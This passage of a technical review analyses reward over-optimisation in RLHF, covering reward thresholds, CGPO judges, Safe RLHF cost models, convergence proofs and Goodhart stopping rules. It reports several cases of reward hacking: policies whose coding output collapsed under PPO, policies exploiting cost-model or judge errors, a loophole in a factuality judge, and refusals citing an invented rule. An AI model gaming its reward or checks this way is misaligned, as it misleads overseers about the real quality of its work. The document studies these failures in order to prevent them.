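Each prompt's arbitrary offset also matters less for an average than for a fixed ceiling. Over a fixed set of prompts, the offsets add the same constant to the policy's average and to the measured proxy point, but the threshold becomes wrong if the mix of prompts changes. The average can also hide large differences between prompts, because very high scores on some can make up for poor ones on others.

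Safe RLHF similarly limits the average harmfulness of responses while maximising helpfulness. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replaced that constraint with stricter ones. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harmfulness scores, which can rule out a few terrible responses that a good average would hide.

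### Finding the multiplier before training

The exact solution also raises doubts about one explanation for ξ-PPO's success. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that learning the weights together with the policy helps because training with fixed weights, even optimal ones, may not lead to the right policy. That can happen in constrained problems where several policies achieve the same weighted total. But with KL divergence in the objective, only one policy is optimal for given weights, so in theory a developer who knew the final weights could train on a fixed weighted sum and reach the same policy. The method's advantage would then lie in finding good weights and adjusting them during training.

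It may even be possible to find the multiplier before training. For a single reward, define

D(μ) = E[log Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(μ · r(x, y))] − μθ,

where the sum runs over all responses to a prompt and the average runs over prompts. The slope of D is the average reward of the solution with multiplier μ, minus θ. D is convex, so the right multiplier lies at its minimum, and estimating it needs only responses from the reference model. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) derives a convex function of this kind for alignment with constraints, and trains the policy only after finding the multipliers.

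*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses similar calculations to estimate how much KL divergence a target requires. For the optimal policy, the gain in average reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions:

E_policy[r] − E_ref[r] = β · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)].

In the example with a target of 5, μ is 0.77, so β is 1.30. The two divergences are 0.56 and 0.59, and their sum times β is 1.5, the difference between the target and the reference model's average reward of 3.5. The paper proves that the entire trade-off between reward and KL divergence can be estimated from the reference model's responses, so a developer can check before training whether a target would require too much KL divergence.

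Such estimates are least reliable where exploits matter most. In the example, a sample of 1,000 responses from the reference model would contain no exploit about 90% of the time, and the estimate would then suggest that no policy can average more than 5. The estimates also use only proxy reward, so they show how far a policy must move from the reference model to reach a target, but not whether the target lies beyond the proxy point.

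### Oscillating policies

Alternating updates can overshoot the threshold. When METEOR is below its threshold, its weight grows. The weight may still be high when the score reaches the threshold, so the score continues past it. The weight then falls, and the score may drop too far. Over many cycles, the average score can be on target even though most checkpoints miss it.

The theory has the same gap, since it guarantees, under idealised assumptions, that the average of all the policies and multipliers visited during training converges to the solution, but not that the last policy does. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a result by Ding and colleagues (2020) that bounds the average constraint violation in proportion to 1/K^(1/4) after K updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates. These results guarantee nothing about the single checkpoint a developer normally deploys. *Provable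 Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) does prove that the last policy converges, but for a modified algorithm.

Moskovitz and colleagues say that oscillation is worst when the threshold lies in the middle of a reward's range. Proxy points often lie there, because quality rises on one side of them and falls on the other. In the dialogue experiments, ξ-PPO's METEOR multiplier also oscillated, but with long stable periods in between. Averaging over seeds can hide the problem, so plotting individual runs is a better check.

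### A test with a learned reward model

METEOR and intent compare a reply with a known human answer, which most RLHF prompts don't have. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ξ-PPO in a more typical setting, as a baseline for its own method. The policy was Alpaca-7B. The researchers used a gold reward model built from Llama3-8B to relabel 30,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on them.

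They changed ξ-PPO in several ways:

- They used a single learned reward instead of two text metrics.
- They measured the proxy point in several PPO runs without a KL penalty and kept the most conservative value.
- They replaced tanh with simple clipping of the multiplier to between −1 and 1. Their larger batches meant fewer updates, and with tanh the multiplier reacted too slowly.

ξ-PPO kept the proxy reward close to the threshold, but the gold reward went on changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that proxy reward alone may not be enough to show where over-optimisation begins. They also found the training unstable, and response lengths varied more unpredictably than under any other method they tried.

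Many policies can have the same average reward, so quality can change while the average stays fixed. In the example with three responses, a policy that always gives the sound answer averages 5, and so does one that gives the exploit 30% of the time and the weak answer 70%. Minimising KL divergence should eventually select one policy with that average, but training may end before it does. Clipping also allows the multiplier to reach exactly 1, which reduces the weight on KL divergence to zero. The policy can then rise to the threshold as it would under PPO without a KL penalty, and the penalty keeps it close to the reference model only after that.

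The threshold may also have been wrong for constrained training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty raises proxy reward but not gold reward at a given divergence, so the same proxy score can correspond to different gold scores with and without a penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, measured proxy points in runs without a penalty, then used them in runs that minimised KL divergence. A proxy point depends on both the reward model and the training method, so it would be safer to measure it again under the constrained method.

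Dai and colleagues compared their method, *behaviour-supported policy optimisation* (BSPO), with PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with one, and two methods that combined four reward models. BSPO extends the reward model so that it also predicts which tokens appeared in its training data. If a token has a predicted probability below 1 in 10,000, the critic learns to give a very low value to any response that contains it. The policy therefore avoids responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, while the rewards for responses similar to that data stay the same.

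BSPO achieved the highest gold reward with all three proxy models, while most of the other methods continued to over-optimise. With the 2.7-billion-parameter proxy, it also had the highest win rate against the original Alpaca-7B. Its rule picked out responses containing unfamiliar tokens, on which the proxies were less accurate. They matched the gold model's preferences in only 58% to 62% of comparisons between such responses, compared with 72% to 76% when the responses contained only familiar tokens. A target for the average score can't distinguish between the two kinds.

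The comparison does not settle how well reward thresholds work in general. Dai and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, and they used a single reward, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues designed ξ-PPO to balance several components. Dai and colleagues also left ξ-PPO out of a further test with GPT-4o as the judge, which compared BSPO only with PPO and one ensemble. Still, the finding that gold reward changed while proxy reward stayed constant is hard to dismiss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which compares safeguards in training, selection and prompt optimisation, states the general rule that a constraint's guarantee depends on the quantity it actually controls.

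### Later uses of reward targets

Most work since then has used reward targets as minimum requirements. *MAP* (Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette) lets users set target levels for values such as helpfulness, harmlessness and positivity, and solves the constrained problem with multipliers. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds while the model generates text, without retraining it. The method maximises one reward and requires only an acceptable level of the others, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. When it maximised helpfulness with a threshold on harmlessness, its rate of wins and ties for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, was 22.3% higher than the best earlier method's.

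These thresholds do not stop the policy from exploiting the reward it still maximises. Setting only a minimum for the constrained rewards also does not stop the policy from pushing them too high. μ-PPO avoids most of this overshoot only because its main objective pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

Developers also choose targets without locating a proxy point. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) requires the policy to close 70% of the gap in helpfulness reward between the starting policy and a greedy one. If the starting policy averages 1 and the greedy policy 3, the target is 2.4. This rule is easy to apply because it needs no gold measurements, but without them developers can't tell whether quality has already begun to fall at 2.4.

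Other researchers have continued to look for the turning point itself. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes an algorithm that identifies a "hacking threshold", based on the finding that true performance rises to a single peak and then declines. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* discusses work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who adjust how strongly a model optimises its reward when it generates answers after training. They also rely on an independent reward signal to find the right setting.

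## Constraints checked by judges and cost models

A target for the average reward does not distinguish sound answers from exploits with the same score. Some researchers therefore keep maximising the reward but add a separate test of the responses, such as running generated code or using a second model to check for harmful content.

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) call their version of this idea *constrained generative policy optimisation* (CGPO). It maximises the average reward under two conditions. Every response must pass all the tests for its task, and the KL divergence from the reference model must stay below a limit. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), which builds on CGPO, prints the first condition as requiring only that the probability of passing be above zero. This version is far weaker, since a policy that almost always fails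 would meet it.

### The judges

Xu and colleagues call each test a *judge*. They chose the judges to cover faults they already knew their reward models had. Three are ordinary programs:

- The maths judge reads the last sentence of a solution and compares the answer with the known one.
- The coding judge extracts the code from the response and runs it through unit tests.
- The instruction judge uses string matching to check requests such as "answer the question in two paragraphs".

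The other three are language models. One detects refusals of harmless requests, one compares factual answers with a known answer, and one, LlamaGuard2, checks for unsafe content. The code compares the probabilities of the judge's two possible verdicts and takes the more likely one instead of sampling.

Xu and colleagues choose the reward model, judges and KL limit separately for each type of task, although general chat, instruction following, and maths and coding all share one reward model. They set a loose KL limit for maths and coding because the judges for those tasks are precise, and a stricter one for general chat. CGPO therefore still relies on the KL limit where it has no precise judge.

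### How a violation changes the update

Before applying the judges, CGPO turns the reward model's score r into σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of one comparison response to the same prompt. This is the PAR reward with a single reference. Xu and colleagues then offer three ways to update the policy.

The first, CRPG, gives a response a reward of σ(r − r_ref) if it passes every judge and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the batch average. Suppose three responses with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 pass, and an exploit with a reward of 0.99 fails. The exploit's reward drops to 0 and the average is 0.5, so its advantage is −0.5 and training makes it less likely. Without the judge, its advantage would be +0.24, the highest of the four.

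CRPG also multiplies each reward by 1 − log(π/π_ref)/KL_max, or by 0 if that is negative. The reward therefore shrinks as the response becomes more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and it is zero once the log ratio reaches KL_max.

The second, CRRAFT, discards responses that fail a judge or exceed the KL limit, then fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring response that remains. It does not train the policy to avoid the discarded responses.

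The third, CODPO, applies DPO to the highest-reward passing response and the lowest-reward failing response. Choosing the lowest-reward failure is a weakness when the aim is to remove exploits. If a weak answer scoring 2 and an exploit scoring 12 both fail, CODPO trains against the weak answer, not the exploit.

### The collapse on coding tasks

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 70B model and warmed it up with 3,000 steps of DPO. They then ran PPO and each version of CGPO for 600 steps. The table gives scores in percent. They ran MBPP and HumanEval, which are tests of short Python programs, both with no worked examples in the prompt and with four.

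| | Warm-up | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, no examples | 51 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 75 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Unsafe responses | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
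| False refusals | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

Under PPO, the coding scores without examples in the prompt fell almost to zero, which Xu and colleagues call severe reward hacking. Yet with four examples, the same policy solved 62% of MBPP and 66% of HumanEval. It could still program, but without them it probably no longer answered in a form that the test could run. HumanEval scores depended heavily on the prompt even before reinforcement learning, when the fine-tuned model scored 9% without examples and 62% with four.

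The coding judge trains this habit directly, because it fails correct code that is in the wrong format. Xu and colleagues acknowledge these errors but argue that they also teach the policy to follow instructions. Part of CGPO's lead on these tests may therefore come from formatting.

PPO also used one reward model for all tasks, while CGPO used three. In a second experiment without this difference, the researchers ran CRPG without judges and left everything else the same. Its zero-shot coding scores also collapsed, after about 180 steps. MATH and GSM8K scores still rose, but less than with judges.

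This run is also relevant to reward shaping, though Xu and colleagues do not discuss it that way. Without judges, CRPG collapsed even though it still had its KL limit and trained on a centred reward passed through a sigmoid. Fu and colleagues found that PAR kept policies usable for longer than other rewards did, but they measured chat quality, and such tests might not detect code that no longer runs.

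Judges did not prevent every decline either. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues started CRPG from a model already trained with 14,000 steps of DPO. Late in training, its scores fell markedly on helpfulness, MATH, science questions and coding with four examples, even though the judges were active and one checked maths answers. The researchers suspect that so much DPO had left the policy with too little variety to explore.

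### Safe RLHF and the cost model

*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses a *cost model*, which scores each response for harmfulness instead of giving a pass-or-fail verdict. Training maximises the helpfulness reward minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average cost below a threshold.

The cost model learns from two kinds of label, as *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out. People say which of two responses is more harmful, and they also mark each response as safe or unsafe. With s = 1 for unsafe and s = −1 for safe, the loss for a pair is

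−log σ(c(worse) − c(better)) − log σ(s_worse · c(worse)) − log σ(s_better · c(better)).

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. The other two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, so that zero means the same thing for every prompt and a threshold can be set relative to it. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that without this shared zero, the offsets can determine whether the policy meets an absolute threshold. Requiring the policy to improve on the reference model by a set amount avoids the problem, but that is a different constraint.

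A Lagrange multiplier λ sets the weight of the cost. PPO trains on (r − λc)/(1 + λ), so at λ = 1 reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 4 the cost has 80% of the weight. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that also handle images, gives the update as

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J,

where J is a moving average of the cost and α a step size. This keeps λ positive, but makes a small multiplier slow to react. With α = 0.1 and an average cost of 2, a multiplier of 1 grows by 22% in one update, while a multiplier of 0.01 grows by 0.2%. If the policy has been safe for a long time and λ has shrunk, a new harmful habit can persist for many updates before the cost regains its weight.

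*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) limits only the average cost of responses. It starts from the stricter rule that every response must have a cost of at most zero, then relaxes it because it is hard to enforce with neural networks. The method needs two trained models, compared with three in Safe RLHF. It first trains a policy with ordinary DPO, then uses that policy's log ratios in place of a helpfulness reward model in a second round of DPO on harmfulness comparisons.

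*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF training shifted the cost model's scores for Alpaca-7B's responses to adversarial prompts towards harmless.

Stricter limits on harm usually reduce helpfulness somewhat. CGPO's judges have no adjustable threshold, but its results show a similar trade-off. CODPO had the fewest unsafe responses, 1%, but refused 24% of harmless requests. CRPG refused only 4% of them but gave unsafe responses 5% of the time.

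Developers can also apply a constraint without retraining the policy, as in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, the satisficing method described earlier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also balances reward against cost during generation and leaves the base model frozen. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* instead trains on preference pairs with the same kind of objective, maximising one reward while setting minimum levels for the rest.

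### Why ordinary updates can circle the solution

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, so it can overshoot its threshold and oscillate in the same way as ξ-PPO.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* explains this with the simplest problem of its kind, in which one player changes x to raise the product x·y and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take simultaneous steps of size α, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so at α = 0.1 the distance grows about twelvefold in 500 steps. The players spiral outwards, although the average of their positions can still approach the solution.

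The paper's remedy is to update the multiplier using a prediction of the next gradient. In its experiments on language models, the multiplier moves by 2g_t − g_(t−1) instead of g_t, where g_t is the current violation. If the violation has just fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, the update uses 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the multiplier slows down before the policy reaches the threshold.

The paper proves that, with this correction, the final policy and multiplier approach the solution, and the error bound shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability.

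A two-response example illustrates the result. The first response has a reward of 1 but may make up at most 30% of the policy's output, and the second has a reward of 0. With a KL weight of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates never settled, but the corrected ones did. However, a linear approximation near the solution, which is not in the paper, suggests that ordinary simultaneous updates would also settle if both step sizes were below about 0.24, because the KL penalty damps the cycle.

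The test on Alpaca-7B has the same limitation, because the researchers chose steps large enough to destabilise the ordinary method. With those steps, the corrected version met the safety constraint and reached a higher reward, so it is more robust to a badly chosen step size. The test doesn't show that a well-tuned ordinary run needs the correction.

### What the proofs leave out for large models

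The minimum-probability assumption guarantees almost nothing for long responses. Even if every token had at least a one-in-a-million chance, the guaranteed minimum for a response of 100 tokens would be 10^(−600). For policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, the proof shows only that training ends near the solution, at a distance that depends on this minimum and on the error in each update. The proof also requires that probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters and that training uses the natural policy gradient, whereas the experiments used PPO.

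More importantly, the theorem takes the reward and cost models as given, so a policy can converge to the solution of a problem whose cost model is wrong.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* bounds the errors in the learned rewards using the number of comparisons, assuming that the true rewards are linear in a known set of features. The paper warns that this bound doesn't automatically carry over to neural reward models trained end to end, and that the method relies on exact averages over all responses, a substantial assumption for free text. The basic bound also loosens quickly as the maximum reward grows. Allowing rewards of up to 5 instead of 1 makes its main term about 2,300 times larger, so the same precision would take some five million times as many comparisons. The guarantee covers the average over a fixed set of prompts, not any single response.

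### A second constraint does not locate the proxy point

A developer cannot use a harmfulness limit to find where the helpfulness reward stops being accurate. In the earlier example of a weak answer, a sound answer and an exploit, suppose the cost model correctly rates all three as harmless. Every policy then meets the limit, λ falls towards zero, and training becomes ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy still gives the exploit 99.6% of the time. Flattery, padding and needless lists are mostly harmless in this sense, so a safety constraint does not prevent them.

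CGPO avoids this problem for maths and code because its judges test the quality that the reward model is supposed to measure. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the reward model scored a wrong solution to a fraction problem at 4.75 and the correct solution at 4.59. An answer checker catches this error at any score, without needing a proxy point. In chat, the judges catch only refusals, factual errors and unsafe content, so any other exploit keeps its full reward.

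Even people who know what to look for can get such tests wrong. In another of the paper's examples, two programs are meant to recognise perfect cubes. The reward model preferred one that compares the input with a long, partly wrong list of numbers, and the researchers labelled the other as high quality. But the program they chose takes a square root where it needs a cube root, so it rejects 27 and would have failed unit tests.

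### When the policy exploits the test

A judge or cost model is another proxy, and training rewards the policy for exploiting its errors. The size of that reward depends on the form of the test. With a cost model, it grows with the margin. While λ is above zero, a response that the cost model mistakenly scores at −20 gains 20λ in reward before normalisation, and it also lowers the average cost. If one response in eleven is scored this way, the other ten can average +2, on the unsafe side, and the constraint is still met. A pass-or-fail judge acts much like a reward ceiling, because it gives no extra reward for passing by a wide margin.

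But an exploit that passes a judge keeps its full reward. Suppose the comparison response scores as high as the sound answer. The sound answer then earns 0.5 under CRPG, and an undetected exploit earns nearly 1. If the judge misses fewer than half of the exploit's variants, the exploit earns less than the sound answer on average. However, training can shift the policy toward the variants that pass, because a judge that compares verdict probabilities gives the same text the same verdict every time.

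The factuality judge has an obvious loophole of this kind. It is prompted to check only whether the response contains the information in the known answer. If the question is who was president in a certain year, a list of every president would meet that criterion. Xu and colleagues do not report that any policy exploited this loophole.

CRPG used LlamaGuard2 as a judge during training, yet a separately trained classifier found unsafe content in 5% of the trained policy's responses, up from 3% before reinforcement learning. The increase could mean that the policy exploited the judge or that it learned to refuse less. The results of the other methods favour the second explanation, since fewer refusals mostly went with more unsafe responses.

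Published evaluations often cannot detect when a policy exploits a cost model. *BeaverTails* measured the drop in harmfulness with a fixed cost model, apparently the one used in training. The convergence experiment on Alpaca-7B also scored its final policies with the models that had trained them. A policy that had only learned to exploit the cost model's errors would show the same improvement.

Two experiments described earlier give the clearest evidence that a policy can exploit either a language model or a simple program if it trains against it for long enough. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge favored refusals that cited an invented rule, and in the one by Cheng and colleagues, repetitive responses passed the answer checker. A developer therefore needs a measure of quality that training does not use.

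## Early stopping with a guarantee in small environments

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that guarantees the *true reward*, their name for gold reward, never falls. The rule needs only an upper bound on how much the proxy reward disagrees with the true reward, and no outside measure of quality during the run. They tested it in environments small enough to write out as a table.

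### Policies as points, rewards as directions

In such an environment, the policy sees a state and takes an action, which leads to a new state with some fixed probability. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(state s and action a at time t),

where the sum runs over all times t and γ is the discount factor. To get the policy's average total reward, multiply each entry by the reward for that state and action and add up the results. The average reward is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure.

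The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. A reward function defines a direction in this space, along which the average reward rises fastest. Any part of the reward function that is perpendicular to the polytope doesn't affect how the reward ranks policies, so Karwowski and colleagues remove it by projection. For a language model that answers single prompts, one such part is an arbitrary constant added to the reward of every response to the same prompt.

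The *projected angle* between two rewards is the angle between the arrows that remain. The two rewards rank all policies in the same order at 0° and in opposite orders at 180°.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Suppose a policy sees two prompts, A and B, equally often and gives each a long or a short answer. Let x be the probability of a long answer to A and y the probability of a long answer to B. Every policy is then a point (x, y) in a square with sides of length 1.

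The proxy reward gives a long answer 4 points more than a short one on prompt A and 2 points more on prompt B, so its average is 2x + y plus a constant. The true reward gives a long answer 4 points more on A but 2 points less on B, so its average is 2x − y. The arrows for the two rewards are (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53.1° apart.

Training starts in the middle of the square and follows the steepest path up the proxy reward.

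| | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Path meets the edge | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The path first runs parallel to the proxy arrow, and the true reward rises because the two arrows are less than 90° apart. At the edge, the policy always gives a long answer to A, so x can't go any higher. Only raising y can now increase the proxy reward, so the path turns and follows the edge, and the true reward falls.

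A polytope with more dimensions has many such edges and faces, and the path turns each time it meets a new one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that on the steepest path the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. The path therefore turns further away from the proxy arrow, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues. But it doesn't have to fall. If a long answer to B were truly 1 point better, the true reward would rise all the way to the corner.

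Gao, Schulman and Hilton, by contrast, attributed most of the fall in language models to answers unfamiliar to the reward model. In the square, the proxy is as wrong about prompt B at the start as at the end. The true reward rises only while gains on A outweigh losses on B.

### The stopping rule

Let θ be an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let α be the angle between the next step and the proxy arrow. The angle between the step and the true arrow could then be as large as α + θ. A step more than 90° away from an arrow lowers that reward, so the rule is to stop once α + θ exceeds 90°. The paper states this as stopping at the first policy π_i for which

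[J₁(π_(i+1)) − J₁(π_i)] / ‖η_(i+1) − η_i‖ < sin(θ) · ‖M R₁‖.

Here J₁ is the average proxy reward, η_i the occupancy measure of π_i and M R₁ the projected proxy arrow. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance. The right side is a fraction, sin θ, of the largest gain that any direction could give. (The paper's pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

In the square, the largest gain per unit of distance is √5, about 2.24, and sin 53.1° is 0.8, so the threshold is their product, 1.79. The policy gains 2.24 per unit on the first stretch but only 1 along the edge, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops the policy when it reaches the edge, where the true reward peaks.

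No step that the rule allows can lower any true reward within the angle θ, while any step that fails the test would lower at least one of them. Karwowski and colleagues also claim that the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path. That doesn't follow in general, because the reward that the next step would lower need not be the one on which the policy does worst.

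Keeping the guarantee can mean giving up some true reward. Suppose a long answer to B is truly 1 point better, which puts the true arrow only 12.5° from the proxy, but the developer knows only that the angle is at most 53.1°. The rule still stops at the edge and gives up a tenth of the available gain in true reward. It would continue to the corner only if the bound were 26.6° or less. The paper's formula for the most that stopping can lose is loose. In the original example, with both arrows scaled to length 1, it gives a maximum loss of 1.08, while the actual loss is 0.34.

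### How often the true reward fell, and what the rule cost

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in several kinds of environment:

- grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some with a path that costs nothing to walk,
- smaller grids with a cliff that the policy may slip over,
- branching trees,
- environments of up to 512 states with random transitions.

Each environment had two randomly drawn reward functions. The first served as the true reward, and ten blends of the two, in different proportions, served as proxies.

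The experiments varied the optimisation pressure in two ways. One adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the reward (α here is not the angle in the stopping rule). The other chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. As α decreases, the policy goes from almost random to almost optimal. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty for moving away from a policy that picks every action equally often, so these experiments show the effect of weakening such a penalty rather than following the checkpoints of a single run.

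The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, and the errors in random rewards may not resemble the mistakes people make when they design a reward. Falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when later rewards counted for more. The number of states made no significant difference.

The true reward never fell with the stopping rule. The theorem already implied this result, because the researchers had generated both rewards and could supply the true angle. The amount of true reward lost by stopping was surprising. The table gives this loss as a percentage, with the entropy bonus as the measure of optimization pressure.

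| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44.5% | 44.4% |
| Grid with a free path | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| Plain grid | 28.8% | 21.1% |
| Tree | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Random transitions | 10.4% | 0.1% |

The other measure of pressure gave almost the same losses. Stopping raised the reward in some runs, but in every kind of environment at least one run lost nearly all of its reward. Losses were smaller when the angle was small.

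Stopping early usually lost more reward than the fall it prevented would have. For the cases with a fall, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the loss from stopping to the size of the fall. The line predicts a loss of about 39% for the smallest falls, and no loss only once the fall reaches about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. It explains just 23% of the variation, but the average fall was below 3% of that range in most of the follow-up tests on random environments. The researchers recommend the stopping rule only where avoiding a fall is essential.

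### What changes with a language model

Nobody knows the angle between a reward model and what people want, but Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements. High accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data distribution and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training moves the policy away from that distribution, although a sufficiently low expected error does rule this out.

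Another problem is that the angle, as defined, would depend almost entirely on how the reward model scores gibberish. For a single prompt, the angle's cosine equals the ordinary correlation between the two rewards over all possible responses, with every response counting equally. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

A different measure of distance wouldn't avoid this. The projected angle belongs to a family of measures for comparing reward functions that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) developed in *STARC*. They prove that a distance in this family gives upper and lower bounds on how badly a policy trained on one reward can do on the other. Any measure that gives both bounds must be within constant factors of theirs. Such a measure has to count gibberish because its guarantee covers every policy, including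 one that writes gibberish.

Following the steepest path exactly is also infeasible, because the algorithm must project the direction of the proxy reward onto the edges of the polytope, and the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states. Even in their small environments, Karwowski and colleagues approximated the path with the two measures of pressure.

A neural policy won't follow the steepest path either, because changing its answer to one prompt also changes its answers to others. This affects how much reward the rule gives up by stopping early, but not its guarantee, which holds step by step on any path. The loss could be large. If random noise moves the policy sideways twice as far as the update moves it along the proxy arrow, α is 63.4° and the rule stops at once unless θ is below 26.6°. Setting the bound on the angle too low is more serious, because it removes the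 guarantee.

Readers of an online post introducing the paper *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* under the same title raised related objections. One doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent in a polytope. Another argued that Goodhart's law concerns "generalization, not approximation". When a colonial government paid for dead snakes, people began to farm them, and the number of dead snakes stopped being even roughly the right measure. The square shows that a fall can happen without any such breakdown. But a developer who assumes a bound on the angle is also assuming that no such breakdown exists among untested responses, which is in doubt with a learned reward model.

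### Measuring disagreement on the reference model's responses

Later work replaces the angle with something a developer can measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference model. The two rewards may differ by any amount on responses that the reference model rarely gives. Let σ_proxy and σ_true be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference model. The paper proves that

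(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where both gains are improvements over the reference model. The χ² divergence is the policy's average of π/π_ref, minus 1, and it grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favours rare responses.

The bound guarantees an improvement when the standardised proxy gain divided by √χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). If r is the cosine of an angle θ, then √(1 − r²) is sin θ. The stopping rule also compares the gain per unit of distance with sin θ, but the bound weights each response according to its probability under the reference model.

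This weighting makes a large difference in the earlier example with three responses. Suppose the weak answer, the sound answer and the exploit have true rewards of 2, 5 and 0 and proxy rewards of 2, 5 and 12. If all three responses count equally, the angle between the rewards is 126° and no step that increases the proxy reward is safe. The reference model gives the exploit only 0.01% of the time, so with its weights r is 0.997, the angle is 4.6° and the threshold is 0.080. A policy that always gives the sound answer scores 0.998 and passes, while one that always gives the exploit scores 0.057 and fails.

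The new guarantee is weaker because it ensures only that the policy is better than the reference model. In the square, the policy at the final corner passes this kind of test compared with the starting point, even though its true reward has fallen from 1.25 to 1.

The guarantee can also be very conservative. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed, r is 0.6 and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. The χ² divergence is then (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and the guarantee holds up to n = 7. At r = 0.9, it stops holding between n = 50 and n = 60.

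Rare exploits make r hard to estimate, because even 1,000 responses from the reference model would probably contain none. Proxy and true reward would then agree perfectly in the sample, so r would appear to be 1 and the threshold would drop to 0, which would let the exploit through.

Laidlaw and colleagues used their bound to design a penalty on √χ² rather than a stopping rule. They tested it in RLHF with a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread across seeds for KL. They chose both penalty weights using the true reward, which a developer would also have to measure.

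For single responses, penalising the policy's probabilities is the same as penalising its occupancy measure. Over many steps the two penalties differ, because small changes in each action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the best penalty on action probabilities gave a true reward of −73,400, about the same as the base policy's −72,600. The best penalty on occupancy measures raised it to −47,600. This difference will matter for language models that act over many turns.

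Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the bound by working out the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. With the proxy standardised, the worst-case gain is

r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

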